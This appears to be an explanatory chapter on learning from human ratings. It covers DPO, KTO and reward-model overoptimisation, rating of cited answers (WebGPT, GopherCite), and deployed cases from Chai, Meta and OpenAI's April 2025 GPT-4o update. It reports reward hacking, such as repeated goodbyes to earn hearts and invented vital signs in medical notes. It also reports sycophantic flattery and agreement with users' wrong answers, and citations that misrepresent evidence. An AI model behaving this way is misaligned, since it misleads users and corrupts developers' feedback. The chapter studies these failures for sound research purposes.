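| β | Odds multiplied by | A's share if it starts at 50% | A's share if it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |

If the starting policy gives both answers equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give A as often as raters preferred it. With β = 0.1, it almost always gives the answer that a modest majority of raters preferred. A starting policy that gave the wrong date only 10% of the time would still usually be right after training with β = 1, but with β = 0.1 it would be wrong 87% of the time.

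Dandapanthula and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model. They asked a 27-billion-parameter language model trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's. A second copy of the model, instructed to reward agreement with the user, scored the answers. At first the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers then used the formula to calculate the best policy, with a strength equivalent to β = 0.25, and it chose the wrong answer 37.7% of the time.

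Nobody can calculate the best policy for ordinary answers, because Z is a sum over every possible text. Instead, a reinforcement-learning algorithm moves the policy toward the best one in small steps, using one batch of answers at a time. The most common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how much the policy can change in each step.

### Training without a separate reward model

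The formula for the best policy also works in reverse. Solving it for the score gives

score = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × ln(Z)

so any policy can be read as containing its own reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z is the same for two answers to the same question, so it drops out of the gap:

gap = β × [ln(new ÷ starting probability of the chosen answer) − ln(new ÷ starting probability of the rejected answer)]

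DPO then adjusts the policy to minimise −ln{1 ÷ [1 + exp(−gap)]}. In the Suez example, it gives A the same probability as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does, which is 60% for β = 1 and 98% for β = 0.1.

Separate thumbs are harder to use this way, because there is no second answer to cancel Z. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) measures each answer against a reference point instead. It takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. In KTO the reference point is the policy's average drift, which is an estimate of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For each rated answer, let

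u = β × [ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) − average drift]

and let σ(u) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−u)], which rises from 0 to 1 as u rises. The losses are

thumbs-up: weight × [1 − σ(u)]

thumbs-down: weight × σ(u)

Training lowers the loss by making approved answers more likely than the average drift would, and disapproved answers less likely. Developers can weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently to make up for a shortage of either. The loss curve is flat at both ends, so a rating has little effect if the policy already fits it very well or contradicts it very strongly, which gives some protection against accidental clicks.

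KTO gives no protection against a mistaken majority. If 60% of people approve of A, 40% disapprove and the weights are both 1, the average loss is

0.6 × [1 − σ(u)] + 0.4 × σ(u) = 0.6 − 0.2 × σ(u)

This keeps falling as A becomes more likely, so KTO keeps pushing the model towards A. A cross-entropy classifier would instead settle at predicting a 60% chance of approval.

### Overoptimisation

In the Suez example, the reward model faithfully reproduces bad ratings. Real reward models also make their own errors, because they have to generalise from a limited number of ratings to answers that nobody has judged. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual result, which is called overoptimisation. Training against a fixed reward model almost always raises the score, but the answers improve in people's actual judgement only for a while and then often get worse.

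Overoptimisation is expensive to measure with human judges, because they would have to rate fresh answers at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had fitted to human comparisons for InstructGPT. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons, always preferring the answer with the higher score, and fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90% of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

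The proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score, using the square root of the KL divergence, d, as the distance from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The starting policy has a gold score of 0. The number a is the early rate of improvement, b is the strength of the later decline, and both depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and the gold score is back to 0 at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

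Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the decline was weaker. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

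In these experiments, the KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. Ending the training sooner would have had the same benefit. Gao and colleagues caution that this result might depend on their settings.

They also considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

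variance of gold scores ÷ (variance of gold scores + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. This effect alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never fall. The gold score did fall in the experiments, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy moving towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

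In this design the gold model is right by definition, so overoptimisation appears even when no rater makes a mistake. Gao and colleagues say the experiment's main limitation is that it leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what is good. A gold model fitted to the Suez comparisons would score A above B, and training a policy to give the wrong date would count as an improvement.

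Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure the quality of answers. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the length of answers didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

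### What more comparisons can do

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues found one in 2026. In their experiments the largest true gain a policy could reach grew roughly in line with

√ln(M)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. This is very slow growth. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, multiplies √ln(M) by about 1.4. Doubling the 300,000 would add less than 3%.

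Their explanation treats training as a search for the best answer in a random sample. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n random answers is on average about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in the simplified version of the problem they can't identify anything better than the best of those, so the gain is at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations. Moving the policy by a KL divergence of K also limits the gain, to √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies. Developers should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller K they gain less than the ratings allow, and with a larger one they risk overoptimisation.

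To test this, the researchers fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to labels from their 70-billion-parameter model, then checked the results on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For the smallest reward model with best-of-n, √ln(M) explained 99% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln(M) without the square root did almost as well for that model, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact shape of the curve. As in the earlier work, another model supplied the "true" quality. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as a next step.

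### Other remedies

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, describes several ways to limit the damage from reward hacking, including early stopping and relying less on the score when choosing among answers. It argues that developers need to both limit how far the policy moves and improve the reward signal. Weaker optimisation doesn't repair an unreliable score, and even a better score can fail under strong enough optimisation.

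One way to improve the score is to refit the reward model to new comparisons as the policy changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with games and simulated robots. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance into k rounds of training and refitting should add b × d × ln(k) to the gold score, if their curve holds in every round. By this formula, going from one round to three helps as much as going from three to nine. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds with a gold model. Overoptimisation weakened from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable procedure, although it left the policy less room to improve.

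Other researchers try to keep the reward model up to date during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that accidentally learned to score answers containing apologies highly. The paper's method feeds information from inside the policy to the reward model, so the scoring changes with the policy and a fixed quirk is harder to exploit.

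Dandapanthula and colleagues look instead at which answers people should rate. If the reward model is wrong only about a rare kind of answer, a random sample of the policy's current answers will include almost none of that kind, and training will then make them common. Their method, envelope sampling, works out what the policy would become if trained against the current reward model. It then samples from that future policy, with extra weight on its less likely answers, and sends the sample to experts.

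The trivia test had 58 questions with two possible answers each. After 256 expert labels on the model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels were on correct answers. With 256 labels chosen by envelope sampling, the error rate fell to 2.1%, below the model's initial 3.1%. Labelling all 116 answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

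The researchers also tried the method on notes that a language model wrote from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge, another language model, rewarded completeness and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using only eight labelled notes. When the eight were ordinary notes, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8%. When envelope sampling had chosen the eight, the share fell to 1.0%. The labels came from a stronger AI model, not doctors, and in the trivia test they came from an answer key. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the reward model is already fairly close to the truth, which developers usually can't check. If the people supplying the new labels shared the Suez raters' mistake, the new labels would contain it too.

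Another approach is to fit several reward models and combine their scores, a set called an ensemble. The combination can simply be the average, or it can be pessimistic and give a lower score where the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for the pessimistic version:

cautious score = −β × ln[average of exp(−score/β)]

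where β is the price in the KL penalty. Suppose two reward models give an answer scores of 2 and 0. With a very large β the cautious score is close to their average, 1. With β = 1 it is 0.57, and with a very small β it approaches the lower score, 0. The formula therefore includes both plain averaging and taking the worst score as special cases.

Ensembles help only where their members differ. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that they work better when the reward models were pre-trained separately than when they are variations on one pre-trained model. Even then they don't eliminate reward hacking, because some failures are common to every member. Averaging over reward models has the same weakness as averaging over raters. Five reward models fitted to the Suez comparisons would all score A about 0.4 above B, and a pessimistic rule that subtracts for disagreement would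 leave that lead unchanged.

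## Rating answers that cite sources

A rater who doesn't know when the Suez Canal opened has to look it up or guess. Suppose answer A, which gives the wrong date of 1859, came with a link to a history of the canal. A rater who opened the page would learn that digging began in 1859 and the canal opened ten years later, but one who didn't might take the link as a sign of careful research. Showing sources could therefore make ratings more or less accurate, depending on whether raters read them.

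### WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser in *WebGPT*. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question, its past actions and the text at its current place on a page. It replied with a command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling down or saving a passage from the page as a reference. After at most 100 commands, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

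GPT-3 couldn't use these commands without training, so contractors recorded 6,209 demonstrations of answering questions with the same browser, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors also made 21,548 comparisons between pairs of the models' answers. Nearly all the questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The developers fitted a reward model to about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The best system used best-of-n with 64 attempts at each question (best-of-64). Raters preferred its answers to those of the imitation-only model 68% of the time. When the developers instead used reinforcement learning against the same reward model, raters preferred the resulting answers to the imitation-only model's 58% of the time. Combining the two methods was hardly better than best-of-64 alone.

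The developers required answers to cite references so that contractors could judge accuracy without doing their own research, which would have been difficult and subjective. Contractors rated how trustworthy the sources were and whether claims were supported, meaning that a reliable reference backed them up or that they were common knowledge. They then gave an overall verdict, in which unsupported information was supposed to count most. Only this verdict was used to train the model, and contractors could skip the other steps in 90% of comparisons.

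Nakano and colleagues argue that people can judge whether sources support a claim more accurately and consistently than they can judge whether the claim is true. Their contractors agreed 73% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did when rating answers that mostly had no sources. The tasks and the treatment of ties differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they don't suggest that raters agree much more often when answers cite sources.

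In the main test, contractors preferred the system's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Imitation alone probably wouldn't have taken the system past 50%, so the developers credit the training on human comparisons. In a second test, the developers removed the references, hired new contractors and told them to check claims with a search engine. These contractors preferred the system's answers to the top-voted answers from Reddit's ELI5 forum 69% of the time. Seeing citations can't have swayed them, but the Reddit answers may have been easy to beat, since many ELI5 questions attract only a few low-effort replies.

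The system did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. "I have no comment" counts as true but not informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's but lower than those for humans. One false answer was that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

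Nakano and colleagues warn that their method encourages a model to pick references that raters will find convincing, even when these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted a question's assumptions. Citations also made its answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much. GPT-3's biases affected what the system searched for and what it left out, and drawing on existing web pages could entrench the beliefs in them. The developers also had to decide which sources counted as trustworthy, and they didn't expect everyone to agree.

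The WebGPT paper also discusses a failure that would look more deliberate. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia and then cite the edited page, and reinforcement learning would probably strengthen this behavior if the model happened to try it. WebGPT couldn't do this because it could only send searches and follow links. The paper suggests training models to find evidence both for and against a claim, as a partial remedy for one-sided references.

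### When a supported claim is false

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) measured whether an answer was true separately from whether its evidence supported it. Their DeepMind system, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google Search, reads the results and writes an answer with one quotation as evidence. The software lets the model quote only text that appears word for word in the source, so it can't invent a quotation.

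Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose between pairs of answers. The developers used only raters who had agreed with the researchers' choices at least 85% of the time, and trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the raters, the reward model saw the quotation but not the rest of the page.

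On 115 short factual questions, raters found the answers from GopherCite's best version both plausible and supported 80% of the time. Human-written answers with evidence from Wikipedia scored 83.5%. On 121 ELI5 questions, which need longer explanations, GopherCite scored 67%. The developers then made it reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined 30% of the questions, its scores on the rest rose to about 90% for the short factual questions and 80% for the ELI5 questions.

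GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. When raters judged the answers without the quotations, using a list of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.2% true and informative. The original Gopher model, which cited nothing, scored 21.2% on this second measure. Gopher's answers were true more often than GopherCite's (31.0% against 22.4%) but less informative.

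GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a passage containing the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said they burn the houses, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, although their comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true.

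Menick and colleagues blame this partly on their training data, which didn't cover metaphorical, satirical or fictional evidence, and partly on the need for a quotation. If no page denies that Red Bull makes people grow wings, a system can't support a denial with a quotation. GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because articles exist that debunk the myth that they use only 10%. The evidence for some true claims, such as the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, doesn't fit in a short quotation. And an accurate quotation from a scientific study can mislead a rater who doesn't know that other researchers failed to replicate the study.

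A source's support for a claim is still useful evidence that the claim is true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbots' claims were more factual when something in their search results supported them, and that claims supported by their own citations scored highest. But a fair number of claims had support only in search results that the chatbot never cited, so a rater who followed every link would have missed the evidence for them.

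### Do people prefer more citations?

The WebGPT contractors, unlike ordinary users, had detailed instructions about references. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from the public through a new section of the Arena website. Visitors asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed chatbots with web search, and could vote for the one they preferred. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, 11,650 people held 24,069 conversations and cast 12,652 votes on 13 models.

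The researchers added features of the answers, such as their length, to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length. For about 800 conversations, the researchers also used language models to compare each claim with the page it cited:

| Citations in the answer | Coefficient |
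|---|---|
| Support the claim | 0.29 |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
| Contradict the claim | no significant effect |

If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, a one-unit lead in either supporting or irrelevant citations, on the study's normalised scale, gives an answer a 57% chance of winning. Fitting a reward model to these votes would therefore do little to make it score supporting citations above irrelevant ones.

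Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and answers with many citations may have had other qualities that voters liked. Answers also did slightly better when they cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly worse when they cited Wikipedia. After looking at some of the losing answers, the researchers suggest that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for a query about recent events.

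In another test, the researchers hid the citations to separate the benefit of searching from the effect of seeing citations. Visitors to Arena's general chat section compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. The version with search won 143 votes and the version without it won 156, with 245 ties. But voters preferred the version with search for factual lookups, so searching seems to improve factual answers even when the sources are hidden.

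In a randomised experiment reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The answers covered nine topics, including gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answers by the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or invented. When Li and Aral analysed each topic separately, the effect was significant for only three. The experiment measured trust rather than choices between answers, but links would probably also influence a rater choosing the more accurate answer.

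### How accurate the citations are

People who don't check citations risk accepting claims that the sources don't support. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches in March and April 2026 and divided the AI Overviews they received into 98,020 verifiable claims. They found that about 11% of the claims contradicted the cited pages or had no support in them (WashU, 2026). The cited sites still had higher average credibility scores than the ordinary first-page results.

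Oumi, an AI start-up, tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between the two tests, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*. But the share of correct answers that readers couldn't verify from the links also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Google says the study has "serious holes".

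The 11% and 56% figures may be more consistent than they look, because the first counts claims and the second counts whole answers. If an answer contains seven claims and each independently has an 89% chance of being supported, the chance that all seven are supported is 0.89⁷, or about 44%, so about 56% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. Seven is just an illustrative number, and the two studies also used different searches and methods.

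Citations in longer AI-written reports may be less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A rater who clicked a link and glanced at the page would usually find nothing wrong.

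When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that had support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when combining too many sources.

Their scoring may sometimes be too harsh, because it applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant only for the last one. Language models did the judging, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of their verdicts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark of similar tools gave much higher figures, between 78% and 94%.

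### How many raters check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured how often people look at citations and how citations affect their trust. They had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations, and some of the citations were random links taken from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, though valid ones raised it more. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

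Participants could see a link's address by holding the mouse over its citation, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and an address doesn't show what the page says. When they looked at random citations, they gave the answers an average score of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A quick look may therefore be enough to remove the undeserved trust. But Ding and colleagues expected sceptical people to look more often, so some of these participants may have already doubted the answer.

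The Suez example shows how many raters would have to check the source to change the result. Suppose answer A links to a page with the correct date, 10% of raters read the page and choose B, and the rest still prefer A by 60 to 40. A then wins 54% of the comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores it higher. A loses its majority only when more than one rater in six reads the page. If the link also impresses the people who don't read it, so that 65% of them choose A, more than 23% of raters have to read it. The required share is higher if the people who read the page are mostly those who would have chosen B anyway.

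Developers can pay raters to check answers against their sources. WebGPT's comparisons averaged about ten minutes each, or roughly 3,600 hours for all 21,548. GopherCite makes checking quicker by showing the evidence beside the answer, but raters see only the passage the system selected. Anyone who carefully read a quotation saying that work on the canal began in 1859 would notice answer A's mistake. Users who vote on answers in passing aren't instructed to read that carefully, and a link or quotation may raise their rating whether or not they read it.

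## Deployed chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Several companies have trained chatbots on the reactions of ordinary users, then tested the results on other users. Chai and Meta published figures from their tests, and OpenAI published an explanation after an update went wrong. Each company was reporting on its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the tests because they don't have access to the users.

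### Chai's engagement signals

Chai runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to choose chatbot replies meant to keep people entertained and coming back.

Chai Research's app recorded when a conversation ended and when a user pressed a button to get a different reply. It also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. In a blog post, the company reported more than 70 million replies a day. Users asked for a new version of about 20% of them and rated about 1%. The company preferred these signals to hired raters' judgements of what is engaging, which it considered costly, inaccurate and biased.

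Irvine and colleagues turned the signals into yes-or-no labels. In the version that worked best, a reply counted as good if the user didn't ask for a different reply and sent at least two more messages. They fitted a small classifier to these labels and left the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot wrote four replies each time, and the classifier chose the one it scored highest, a method called best-of-n.

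To test the method, the researchers assigned new users to different reward models or to none, then followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes compared with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
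| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back, though the margin of error on the day-30 figures is about 4.5 points either way, so the last two rows may not really differ. This is a problem for Chai, which used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention, the share of users who return. Chai normally ran the month-long retention test only on reward models that had already set a new record for conversation length, and the second model in the table would probably not have qualified.

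The 30% gain is relative, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the rate it started from. If 10% of new users had still been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best one would have raised that to 13%.

Star ratings worked less well. About 84% were four stars, the maximum, so a four-star rating didn't distinguish a good reply from an ordinary one. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no measurable effect on conversation length, while one that predicted three stars or more lengthened conversations by about 10%. Most of the useful information seems to have been in the low ratings.

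Conversation length also depends on things other than the content of the replies. When Chai deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter.

Chai had a commercial interest in the result, and the published paper reads like a draft, with some figures still given as "X%". The company released the conversations and labels, so other researchers can refit the reward model, but they can't check the retention figures. The tests also measured only how much people used the app. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves, but someone who keeps talking because they are lonely counts as an equal success.

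### Meta's Love reactions

Meta changed the chatbot itself. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was clearly positive, common enough to collect and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they checked whether people's reactions on their first day with the Meta AI chatbot predicted who would still be using it 8 to 14 days later. A 10-point increase in the percentage of messages with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, went with 8% higher odds of staying. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

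These are correlations, although the researchers adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. They are also small. An 8% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance of staying to 52%, and few people can have put hearts on an extra tenth of their messages when the overall rate is about 0.1%.

The researchers trained a classifier on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart, oversampling messages with hearts to 10% of the data. Given one message that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also took ten versions of the chatbot and averaged the classifier's scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts when real users tried those versions in A/B tests.

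Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to attract hearts. The correlation therefore supports using the classifier to screen new versions before release, but it doesn't show that the classifier's scores stay reliable once a model is trained to maximize them.

For that test, Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which differed only in the weight on the heart classifier. In all three, the reward models for helpfulness and safety, fitted to paid raters' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

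| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lower weight and 28% with the higher one. The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

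The significance test for these figures treats each of the million prompts per version as independent. But Meta assigned users to versions, rather than individual prompts, and a user who likes giving hearts may give several, so the real margins of error are probably wider. The 28% increase would still be significant if the margins were almost three times as wide. The 9.7% increase may be due to chance, because it would stop being significant if the margins were only about 8% wider.

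Some of the change in behaviour was reward hacking. Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye over and over to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Chai and Meta had both chosen their signals with retention in mind, but Chai's rewarded replies that kept a conversation going, while Meta's ended up rewarding replies that closed it. Han and colleagues don't report whether the new versions brought more people back.

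The goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, or about 21,000 more per million. If each was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, they added about 21 hearts per million messages, out of a total increase of 280. Most of the rest probably came from a warmer tone. The researchers found that answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

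The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". These percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model is a Bradley-Terry model, whose scores have no fixed zero. But if every pair of answers differed by the average gap of 0.25, then by the model's formula, paid raters would prefer the version trained without hearts to the one trained with the higher weight 56% of the time. The corresponding figure for the lower weight is 52%. The loss of helpfulness is therefore slight with the lower weight and moderate with the higher one.

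The classifier also gave low scores to some correct refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. The researchers tried filtering these cases out of the training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. Safety violations still rose from 11.4% to nearly 13%, so the safety reward probably compensated only in part.

The classifier was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, which is its most serious weakness for a question-answering system. Han and colleagues read through the messages with hearts and found that some were factual answers that seemed correct to the user. They concluded that their classifier was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

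### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

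OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also changed the chatbot's memory and added newer data.

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users in an A/B test and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The new version also did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

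OpenAI writes that some of its expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, felt its behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a stronger warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

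The A/B test was a weak check on the training because OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for both. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in the training data, it will probably earn one in the test too. Only the testers who had doubts were judging the model on something other than whether users liked it.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

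### How much the thumbs contributed

Accounts of the cause differ. In an early assessment, OpenAI blamed the combination of changes. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company also thought that user feedback had "likely" amplified the problem, and that the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

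Neither account includes a sycophancy test of the same update trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so how much that signal contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

Some evidence also suggests that the new signal was not solely to blame. The version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, before the company added the signal, and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. Other kinds of user rating may have contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models' behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on millions of choices that users had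 made between two answers.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the April update properly, because it had expected the effects to be subtle.

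In its first statement, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. How much this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people return, the rejected update would have scored well, since people in the A/B test returned to it more often. Asking people weeks later whether the chatbot's advice had turned out well would be more informative, but much slower and more expensive.

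Outside experts doubted that sycophancy could be fixed quickly. One told Fortune (2025) that targeted changes might help a little, but that fully addressing the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train their models.

### Company practice since the rollback

OpenAI still uses people's reactions to train part of ChatGPT. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should answer. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continually trains the router on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct. Here, users' preferences affect which model answers but don't directly change what that model writes.

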